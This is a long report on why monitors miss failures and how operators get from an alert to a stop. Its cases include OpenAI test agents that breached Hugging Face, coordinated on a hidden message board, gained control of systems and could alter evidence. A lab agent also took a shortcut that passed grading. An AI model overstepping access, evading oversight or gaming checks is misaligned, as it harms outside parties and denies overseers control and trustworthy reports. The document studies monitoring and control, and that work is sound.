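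Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), so people could not read them all in six days. METR gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case of the model deliberately misleading it, but was not confident that it would have noticed such a case.

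The surviving data also had gaps. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Some transcripts had lost material when the agents' virtual computers reset. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control over OpenAI's systems to alter the message board, and OpenAI did not copy it until the next day. METR thought major changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. In an ordinary software failure, the failing system seldom has a reason or a way to change the evidence.

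These gaps hardly affect the date of the breach, because Hugging Face's account independently places it on that weekend. The dates of OpenAI's alerts and decisions are less certain. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings but has not said which ones, and METR did not check when OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem. The public evidence for the 27 June alert and the advice to carry on is OpenAI's own account. That account is more credible because it is an admission against the company's interest, but it does not rule out earlier warnings that OpenAI has not found or disclosed.

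## Finding out why monitoring missed a failure

Most operators in these cases had monitors, tests or evaluations, and many of these worked as designed while the failure continued. More checks of the same kind would often have helped little. For example, a faster alert on server errors would not have revealed ChatGPT's flattery, nor would a test for flattery have shown that Claude requests were going to the wrong servers. Before recommending a new check, an analyst has to work out why the existing ones missed the failure.

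### Six questions to ask of a record

A monitor catches a failure only if it measures the right quantity, in the right place and for the right group, if reliable evidence for judging that measurement arrives in time, and if somebody notices the alert. The six questions in the table follow that order, and each "no" is a gap. An analyst should ask all six, because one failure can pass through several gaps.

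| Question | Sign of a "no" in the record | Example | Check that closes the gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the quantity that went wrong? | Existing measures looked normal, and the operator later promises a new one | OpenAI's evaluations did not count how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins | A monitor or evaluation for that quantity | It covers only failures that somebody has thought of |
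| Was the monitor running where the failure happened? | The operator mentions an exception, such as a test environment or a type of order | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach | A list of environments and their monitors, and an alert when a monitor sends no results | Computing costs, and more alerts to check |
| Did anyone measure the affected group separately? | A few users had severe problems while the totals barely moved | Anthropic's routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model | Separate figures for each slice, meaning a subset such as one region or server type | More false alarms, and the right slice is rarely known beforehand |
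| Did the ground truth arrive in time? | The first evidence is an outcome, such as a dispute or a resale | Zillow waited months to learn what a house would sell for | An earlier stand-in, or a small sample that people check by hand | Stand-ins can mislead, and checking by hand is slow |
| Did the check use different data and assumptions from the system? | The system passed the check, but users then rejected it | OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to test it | A check with another source of data or another method | Building and maintaining the second source |
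| Could staff pick out the alert? | Investigators find an unread warning afterwards | Knight Capital's staff received 97 error emails before the market opened | Fewer alerts, ranked by urgency | Some real failures no longer raise an alert |

A renamed column hid every card's past disputes from the hypothetical bank's fraud model for six weeks. Monitoring missed the failure because nobody measured the share of zeros in that feature, and the new disputes that the bank did measure took weeks to arrive. If the bank had also had a daily report on cards with past disputes that read the same renamed column, the report would have been wrong in the same way as the model.

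An analyst who stopped investigating after finding the late disputes would recommend collecting them faster, which is expensive and could save only part of the six weeks. An engineer might be able to build a count of zeros in an afternoon.

Many quantities go unmeasured partly because engineers add monitors after something has gone wrong, as *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (2024) describes. According to *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024), developers create monitors by trial and error, using knowledge their team has never written down. An outside expert at the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on also said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

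A monitor that has stopped working is also easy to overlook. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incidents in ordinary software, found that support tools seemed to be less well tested and monitored than the main systems, although a defect in them can affect every part of the response. An alert for missing results is one of the easier checks in the table to add.

### How a fault disappears in a total

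Suppose an assistant handles 90% of requests successfully, and a fault lowers the success rate to 70% for 0.8% of requests. The success rate over all requests falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, from 90% to 89.84%.

To detect the fall, the operator compares a period before the fault with a period after it. The number of scored requests it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

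where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The part in square brackets reflects how much success rates vary by chance.

For all requests together, *n* = 7.84 × 0.1813 ÷ 0.0016² ≈ 555,000. For the affected slice alone, *n* = 7.84 × 0.30 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 59.

If a person scores these requests at one minute each, 59 requests take about an hour and 555,000 take more than four years of full-time work. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, halving the affected share roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. When Anthropic's misrouted share reached 16%, about 1,570 scored requests would have been enough under the same assumptions.

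Testing many slices separately produces more false alarms. If the operator divides its traffic into 125 slices of 0.8% each and tests every slice daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about six false alarms on a day with no fault. It can avoid most of them with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. That raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.54 and the number of requests per slice from 59 to 144. The operator would then score 18,000 requests across all the slices, about a thirtieth of the 555,000.

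This saving depends on one slice containing the whole fault. If requests from every country go to the faulty servers at the same rate, slicing by country leaves the fault just as diluted, with less data in each slice. The operator would have to slice by server. The operator could try every property it records, but the number of slices grows quickly. Ten properties with five values each give 50 slices, and pairs of those values give another 1,125. Without a correction, these pairs would produce about 56 false alarms a day.

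Few teams seem to have reached this problem. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and other firms. Participants in three groups recorded properties that could divide their data, such as device type. Only one group had defined slices, such as "power users" with more than 20 sessions a week.

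An easier first step is to store the model version, server and region with every request. The operator can then examine any slice it has reason to suspect, without testing every slice daily.

### Drift tests when ground truth is late

When outcomes arrive too late, operators often test for drift, meaning that the distribution of a system's inputs or outputs has moved away from the reference data. The Population Stability Index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into groups and adds up

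(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

over the groups, where *e* is a group's share of the reference data and *a* is its share of the new data. Identical distributions score zero, and many operators raise an alert at 0.2.

With little data, chance alone can push the index past that threshold. If the reference data falls evenly into ten groups, a batch of 50 new records should put about five in each, but some groups will easily end up with two or eight. A group of two and a group of eight together add 0.083 to the index, so three such pairs push it past 0.2 even though the source of the data hasn't changed.

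In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using a public income dataset. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and almost never with more than 250. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on less than one day in 30 at every batch size.

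A test that raises few false alarms is useful only if it also detects real changes, so Singh then shifted people's ages by five to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features at once, missed nearly all of the drift at its default settings. Dilution may again be the reason, since only one of the 14 features had changed.

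The study used one dataset and one kind of drift, so the threshold of about 200 records may not apply elsewhere. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

Even a correct drift alarm may not matter. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a program may have failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are as loyal as ever. A drift test can give the same result in both situations.

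Leest and colleagues simulated both situations, and a mixture of the two, and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) without knowing which customers had left. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, which assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches current customers with past ones and reuses the known outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

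| What had really changed | Assuming the score is unchanged | Assuming customers changed | Assuming recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right and did worse than no method when the assumption was wrong. When both things had changed, assuming that the score had stayed the same gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old data with known outcomes, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. An operator can do this only if it already records which steps in its data pipeline have failed, and those records would often reveal the fault by themselves.

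Repeating a test every day also accumulates false alarms, about 18 a year if the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that treats the whole period of use as a single test. It raises an alarm only if the model's error seems to have risen by more than a set tolerance, so harmless drift should not trigger it. In experiments, it detected several types of harmful shift while keeping false alarms under control. However, without ground truth it has to estimate the errors, and it could miss a fault that also distorts those estimates.

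Sometimes the operator can pay to get the missing ground truth. Participants in three of the seven focus groups had systems whose own actions hid the outcomes, as happens when the hypothetical bank blocks a payment. If the bank blocks 1,000 payments a day, averaging €80, it could let a random 1% of them through. That would cost at most €800 a day in fraud, and after a month the bank would have 300 outcomes from which to estimate how often it turns away honest customers. Letting cases through is harder to justify when a wrong decision could injure someone.

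### Canary releases and fixed test queries

In a canary release, engineers compare a small group of users on the new version with everyone else over the same hours, so a holiday or news event affects both groups about equally. If the new version does worse, they withdraw it before most users receive it.

By the formula above, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 scored requests in each group. A service with a million requests a day could send 1% of them to the new version and have enough data in about nine hours. A service with 20,000 requests a day would need 19 days at the same percentage, so it would have to either wait or expose more of its users to a possible fault.

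Canary releases miss faults that don't come from a release, such as bad data from a customer. They can also miss faults that occur only under unusual conditions, as Claude Code's caching bug did, or that appear only later, as Knight Capital's did after its staged installation. Dilution is also a problem, because engineers still need 555,000 requests from the canary group to detect a fault that affects only 0.8% of them.

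A fixed test query is a question with a known answer that the operator repeatedly sends to the live system by the same route as customers' requests. *Failures and Fixes* calls this kind of testing from outside the system "black-box monitoring", and uses "white-box monitoring" for monitoring that relies on the system's own logs. Because the questions stay the same, a change in what customers ask cannot cause the score to fall. The queries also keep running between releases, so they can catch faults that a canary release would miss.

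The choice of test questions greatly affects how many answers the operator needs to detect the fault. Suppose again that 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, where the success rate is 20 points lower. If a healthy system gets 90% of the test questions right, the operator needs 555,000 answers, as before, because the few extra mistakes are hard to distinguish from the 10% it normally gets wrong.

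Suppose the operator asks only questions that a healthy system always gets right, and the faulty servers get 20% of them wrong. A single wrong answer then reveals the fault. Each query has a 0.008 × 0.2 = 0.0016 chance of getting a wrong answer, so the chance of at least one wrong answer in *n* queries is 1 − 0.9984ⁿ. This reaches 95% after about 1,870 queries, or 31 hours at one a minute. If the operator can query each group of servers separately, 14 queries to the faulty group are enough to reach 95%.

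Language models occasionally fail even easy questions, so an operator would repeat a failed query before alerting staff. Questions can also be too easy to reveal damage, since a damaged model may still name the capital of France correctly. The best questions are ones that a healthy model almost always gets right and a slightly damaged one often gets wrong. Finding them takes experiments with deliberately damaged versions of the model. The operator must also make sure that test queries follow the same path as customers' requests.

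### Using complaints as measurements

Complaints can lead engineers to a slice that nobody thought to monitor. To use complaints this way, an operator needs to sort them into fixed categories, link each one to the time, software version and servers involved, and divide the totals by the number of users so that growth in users isn't mistaken for a fault.

Suppose a service receives 40 complaints about bad answers in a day, which is normal. A group of servers that handles 2% of requests should account for 0.8 of those complaints on average. If it accounts for eight, the total is still normal, but the probability of a cluster at least that large arising by chance is about one in half a million. Even if the operator checks 1,000 groups of servers, chance would rarely produce such a cluster. OpenAI's feedback command for Codex makes this kind of comparison possible.

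Reports from people can also be more reliable than alerts from monitors. Chen and colleagues found that 6.6% of the incidents reported by people in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by monitors. The people included engineers as well as customers, and the 6.6% figure covers only reports that became incident records, so raw complaints would probably contain more false alarms.

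Users can complain only about what they notice, and some failures please them. Someone who enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery had no reason to report it. Press coverage can also increase complaints when there is no new fault. Linking complaints to individual requests raises privacy problems. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". An operator can avoid some of the privacy problems by analysing only the server and version at first, and reading a conversation only if the user agrees.

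### Rare failures and too many alerts

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001), so about 10 of the roughly 1,010 alerts staff receive are real.

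If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 168 hours on them. At €60 an hour, this costs about €10,100, or roughly €1,000 for each harmful action found. That is a low price for preventing the deletion of a customer's database but a high one for preventing a rude email. The larger danger is that staff who have dismissed 100 alerts in a row will also dismiss the next one, even if it flags a harmful action.

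Catching 100% of harmful actions would add only a tenth of a real alert. Cutting the share of harmless actions the monitor flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the total to about 110 alerts. When failures are this rare, the false-alarm rate affects the staff's workload much more than the catch rate does.

Raising the alert threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it makes the monitor miss more real failures. *Practical data monitoring in the internet-services domain* (2022) reports this trade-off on a public dataset of service measurements. As the threshold rose from three to six standard deviations, a larger share of alerts were real, but the monitor caught a smaller share of real anomalies.

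A second check on the flagged actions can remove most of the false alerts. If it also catches 99% of the harmful actions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave about 20 alerts, half of them real, and would miss another 0.1 harmful actions on average. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both use the same language model with similar instructions, the second may wrongly flag most of the 1,000 harmless actions again.

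Some excess alerts come from duplicate monitors, which developers often create without realising it, according to *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services*. A single fault can then set off several alerts. Merging alerts that have the same cause reduces the number of alerts without raising any threshold, although software may wrongly merge alerts from two faults that happen at once.

*Failures and Fixes* describes detection based on preset thresholds as "fragile and incomplete", and found that tuning the thresholds was continuous, largely manual work. An operator that adds a monitor after every incident therefore takes on more permanent maintenance work each time, and eventually has to decide which old monitors to remove.

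### What reviews of monitoring research support

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers and articles and found more mature methods for tracking model performance and drift than for responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. It found few tools that ran automatically and that operators could adapt to their own systems.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues was narrower, including only sources about monitoring in real use, 94 in total. System performance, such as speed and error rates, and shifts in inputs and predictions were among the properties monitored most often. Most methods for detecting problems ran automatically, but people mostly chose what to measure, so automation does little about problems in quantities that nobody chose to measure.

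Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, fraudsters may start making small supermarket payments, a type of payment that used to be safe. These payments look like the earlier legitimate ones, so a drift test on the inputs detects no change and the fraud model keeps approving them. To detect the drift, the bank needs to know which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

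The focus groups show a similar pattern within companies. Participants in six of the seven groups recorded figures about their models' predictions, and those in four recorded outcomes such as sales. But one participant at an online shop said it was hard to attribute changes in business results to a model, because they appear only at the end of a long chain of other influences.

Of the 94 sources, 15 discussed problems with alert quality and thresholds, and 19 offered ways to deal with them. Naveed and colleagues still list repeated alerts, false alarms and the choice of thresholds as open problems.

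The evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 46 came from outside the formal academic literature, and 33 of those were websites for monitoring tools. Vendors' counts of customers or monitored predictions do not show that their tools detect failures. Many of these tools use a language model to grade another model's answers. Naveed and colleagues found little evaluation of how well such grades agree with those of users and experts, or of whether they stay reliable as the system changes. Operators can test this by having people grade a random sample of the same answers, including some the model rated highly.

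### Evidence that a check shortens detection

A result from Walmart comes closest to showing that a monitor speeds up detection. *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (Wang, Mayville and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns the normal patterns in the retailer's business and technical metrics and combines them with fixed thresholds set by staff. In a three-month validation with more than 25 teams, the system covered 63% of major incidents and cut the average time to detect them by more than seven minutes.

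Unless Walmart assigned the system to teams at random, other changes during those months could explain part of the improvement. We also can't tell from the average whether the system found many incidents slightly sooner or a few much sooner. Seven minutes can be valuable when an online checkout fails, but the result isn't evidence that the same system would notice a gradual decline in a model's answers, which may take weeks to detect.

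Other evidence is less direct. Naveed and colleagues cite the monitoring company Sentry, which claims on its website that its product speeds up the resolution of incidents by 20% to 30% but gives no formal evaluation. Of the nine sources in their review that tested monitoring on a live system, six came from industry and three from academic researchers. Across all the evaluations, technical measures such as accuracy and speed were much more common than measures of effects on staff or the business. The review's catalogue of monitoring techniques does not include canary releases or fixed test queries, so it has no evidence on how much time either saves. Support for those two methods comes from arithmetic and engineers' experience.

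In a controlled test, an operator could insert known faults into a copy of its live traffic at random times, switch a monitor on for a random half of the faults, and compare detection delays with and without it. The staff on call should not know when the faults will come. Naveed and colleagues recommend this approach, called fault injection, with faults ranging from corrupted data to an agent's misuse of a tool. Using a copy protects customers, but the test then leaves out customer complaints, which are also part of oversight.

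Fault injection can also test only for faults that engineers can imagine. To find others, the operator can check a random sample of outputs that no monitor flagged. If reviewers examine 300 and find nothing wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are bad. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a widespread decline in quality, but reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 outputs to rule out, with the same confidence, a failure as rare as the 10 harmful actions in a million.

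## Getting from a warning to a stop

The checks in the previous section can shorten only the detection delay. After detection, the harm continues until someone stops the system. The table compares these two delays in ten of the cases described so far.

| Case | Detection delay | Response delay | What held up the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router | A few minutes at most | Most of 45 minutes | No quick way to stop: Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system |
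| ChatGPT outage, April 2024 | At most 26 minutes | About 3 hours | No diagnosis for 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Cloudflare's bot scores | 3 or 11 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic | No diagnosis for 126 minutes |
| Facebook's News Feed ranking | At most 30 days | 131 to 161 days | No diagnosis, because the surge kept fading and returning |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days at most | About 2 days | No quick way to stop: a safe rollback took 24 hours |
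| Anthropic's misrouted requests | 24 days | 6 days | No diagnosis, because nobody linked the complaints to a routing change |
| OpenAI's test agents | 46 days | 22 days | A judgement that the evaluation could continue |
| AXA Rosenberg's risk model | About 20 months | 9 to 10 months | No diagnosis at first, then no authority: the chairman told staff to leave the error in place |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Unclear | About 4 months | A judgement that the habit was harmless |
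| Two Sigma's unprotected models | Does not apply | At least 53 months | Unknown; staff had recognised the weakness |

Eight of the records give both the detection delay and the response delay, and in the first four rows the response took longer. People noticed those four failures quickly because they were easy to see. Two services went down, a trading account filled up with unwanted shares, and misinformation surged. We can't tell from these cases how common this pattern is, because there are only ten and their records are unusually good.

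The delays in the row for OpenAI's agents depend on which date counts as detection. If the internal team that saw the message board in late May treated it as a possible problem, the detection delay shrinks to about two weeks and the response delay grows to more than seven weeks. The warning did not reach the leaders who ran the response in July, so no one was clearly responsible for acting on it. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

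Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Cloudflare's engineers needed a faster diagnosis. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the scaling error could not overrule the chairman. OpenAI's responders on 27 June had traced the problem but judged it tolerable.

### Stopping before finding the cause

Engineers can limit the damage from a failure by undoing recent changes before they look for the cause. Cloudflare switched two services to older software 32 minutes before its engineers were confident of the cause, and this reduced the harm even though the older software also had a fault.

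But undoing a change blindly can make things worse. Knight's engineers removed the new code from seven healthy servers, which spread the failure to all eight. Undoing a recent change can also achieve nothing, as it would have at Facebook, where the bug was two years old. And it can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it cleared the agents' message board from the live system, although it had preserved the old storage for investigators.

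A pause avoids the first two problems because it doesn't require a healthy earlier version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published the day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, describes one such pause. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

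That pause was relatively easy because the model was only in limited internal use. The hypothetical bank could not switch off its fraud model without a fallback, because it would then have to either block or accept every payment. It would need to write and test that fallback, such as a few fixed rules on amount and country, before the failure.

### How sure to be before stopping

Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects real harm, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would avoid if so, and *C* the cost of a false stop. The operator should stop when

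*p* × *H* > *C*.

Strictly, the right-hand side should be (1 − *p*) × *C*, because a stop is false only when the alert is false. The difference is small when *p* is small.

Suppose a company's AI agents maintain customers' databases, and a monitor flags an agent that may be deleting records. Staff need 30 minutes to check. If the alert is real, the agent will do €200,000 of damage in that time. Pausing the agents costs €5,000 because interrupted jobs have to start again. The company should pause first and check afterwards if the probability that the alert is real is above 2.5% (€5,000 ÷ €200,000).

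The monitor in the previous section raised about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten were real, so *p* was about 1%. Pausing at every alert would cost about €5 million in false stops and avoid about €2 million of damage, so the company should check first. If it cut the monitor's false alarms to a tenth, there would be about 110 alerts and *p* would be 9%. False stops would then cost about €500,000 to avoid the same €2 million, so the company should pause first. Reducing false alarms can therefore make stopping on suspicion worthwhile, as well as saving staff time.

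Demanding proof means waiting until *p* is close to 1. By the formula, this makes sense only if a false stop does almost as much harm as the failure, which might be true of software that dispatches ambulances. For most of the systems in the table, a brief false stop would have done far less harm than the failure did.

The formula's weak point is that responders have to estimate *p* and *H* quickly, often with only part of the evidence. A responder who saw only that agents were misusing a package service would have put *H* quite low, but would have put it higher if they also knew that agents had reached the internet in May. Estimates of *C* are usually better because staff know what they are interrupting. They can see at once what delaying an evaluation would disrupt but can only guess at the harm from a breach two weeks later, and this can bias the decision towards carrying on.

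### Automatic stops and human confirmation

The case for an automatic stop is strongest when harm grows faster than people can react. Knight Capital's positions probably passed their limit within a second, so nobody could have confirmed a stop in time. An automatic stop also works at weekends when staff are away, and it removes the risk that someone will persuade themselves not to act.

A person can consider facts that the monitor does not measure, such as whether a burst of strange activity is a planned test. Requiring a person to confirm each shutdown also keeps a bug in the monitor, or an outsider who learns how to trigger it, from shutting down the service alone.

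An operator can combine human review with automatic stopping by choosing what happens when nobody answers a page. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. Staff who respond could still let a harmless run continue. The company has also begun to let software act before a person does in some cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra, a more capable model than those in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's stated end goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

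An automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic repair, because staff can usually resume a paused job. The less harm a false stop does, the less likely a failure has to be for stopping to make sense.

### OpenAI's paging and pause rules

OpenAI announced new rules for responding to its monitors on 18 August 2026, four weeks after it disclosed the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stages of monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing power and check the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

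OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors surface concerning activity. That target does not include any delay before the monitors surface it.

The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If staff met both limits, they would pause the activity within about an hour of the monitors surfacing a problem. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert.

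The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. OpenAI says only that staff are expected to pause the run, so the pause still depends on people following the rule.

The rule reverses the burden of proof, because somebody now has to show that the alert is false, whereas in June nobody had to show that the evaluation was safe to continue. Whether this would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders that day accepted that the scanning had happened but judged that it did not require a stop. If staff may clear an alert for activity that is real but that they consider unimportant, they could make the same decision again.

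OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitoring covers.

OpenAI's August documents give no figures on how the rules work in practice, including how quickly notifications arrive, what share of pages are false alarms, how often staff have paused a run, and how often they missed the 30-minute limit. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether staff will still take the pages seriously after a few months.

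The evidence the monitors read may also be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

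OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response. It also covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Tests like these can show whether the right alert appears. The company would need unannounced drills or a log of real pages to learn whether a tired engineer pauses a valuable run at 3 a.m.

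### When a known problem comes to seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly judged a technical problem to be a manageable risk, and each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. On her account, what counts as acceptable shifts a little each time nothing terrible happens, and nobody has to knowingly break a rule or ignore a danger.

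In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Ranjit Singh (2026), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, applies this to OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations on 7 July. Singh argues that a repaired service can seem like a return to normal, so the repair becomes sufficient reason to continue and nobody asks what the earlier failures mean for the evaluation as a whole. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to assess the findings of research and security staff before work resumes, and to have the power to demand wider changes and withhold approval. The company would also have to record its reasons for each restart so that others could scrutinise them.

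The proposal is sensible, but the public record only partly fits Vaughan's explanation. Normalisation requires people to know about a problem and get used to it. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board, so they could not have got used to it. The advice of 27 June fits better, because those responders did know. The evidence of normalisation would be stronger if it turned out that the OpenAI researchers who told METR about such boards had known of them since May and stopped finding them remarkable.

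Knight Capital's habit of leaving automated error emails unread is a clearer example on a small scale.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, draws on the wider body of disaster research that includes Vaughan's work. It argues that reliable components are not enough, and that people must study risk in the whole system, including the organisation around the technology. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) The monitor on 27 June was a reliable component, since it raised a correct alert.

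### Partial views and clear ownership

Singh also explains why the separate warnings at OpenAI did not reveal the whole problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see a model behaving oddly within one task. A security tool could detect suspicious use of credentials, and the staff who ran the package service saw it malfunctioning. Hugging Face saw an intruder. Each partial view suggested a different response, such as patching a flaw or restarting a server, and none suggested stopping the evaluation. More reviewers would not have helped unless somebody combined what they found.

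This builds on *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a longer study that Singh wrote with Samir Passi before the breach became public. Passi and Singh argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not the same as oversight, because a person can intervene in time only if they know enough about what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, and have meaningful control over it. Companies tend to add pause controls first, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work, but these controls are of little use to someone who cannot tell when to pause the agent.

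Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. One task required an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

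Passi and Singh also cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. A person with a pause button cannot keep up with that much text from one group of agents, let alone from thousands.

The laboratory's researchers reviewed finished test runs rather than responding to live failures, so the study shows that agents' work is hard to observe but does not measure what shortens response delays. It advises organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or challenge a result, and to give those people the time and training to do so. Otherwise, the nearest employee takes the blame for failures that others caused.

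Clearer ownership and a shared severity scale could solve much of this without requiring anyone to see everything. The scale would require a security engineer and an alignment researcher who notice different signs of the same problem to report it to the same place. OpenAI is now developing such a scale, with triggers that include attempts to bypass boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing other companies' security controls. It also plans to specify which teams must join a response and who decides whether to pause or isolate systems, notify outsiders, and restart.

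Those triggers would have required escalation as soon as somebody recognised the message board in May. But the list closely matches what the agents did in this incident, and the next failure may match no trigger and look harmless to every team. OpenAI has also not named the people who will approve restarts, so it is unclear whether they will have the independence that Singh wants.

Outside security practitioners have had mixed reactions to the plan. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. IANS experts thought the technical report left open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt. A severity scale inside one company would not have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI discover that they were investigating the same attack.

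### AI agents as first responders

Since a missing diagnosis is the most common obstacle in the table, many engineers want AI agents to investigate first. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents answer every alert, fix what they can and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, reports the proposal and objects that such agents are themselves extremely complex software, perhaps the most complex ever built. Hochstein compares putting them on call to automating a control system, because operations work means acting to keep a system healthy.

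In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, gives its own account of an agent responding to an alarm. The alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday because a model's answers were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, and it recommended a next step with evidence. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

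In another case, an alarm seemed to show that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers. Grouping errors by server like this would have helped Anthropic with its misrouted requests, and few engineers would do it by hand in the middle of the night.

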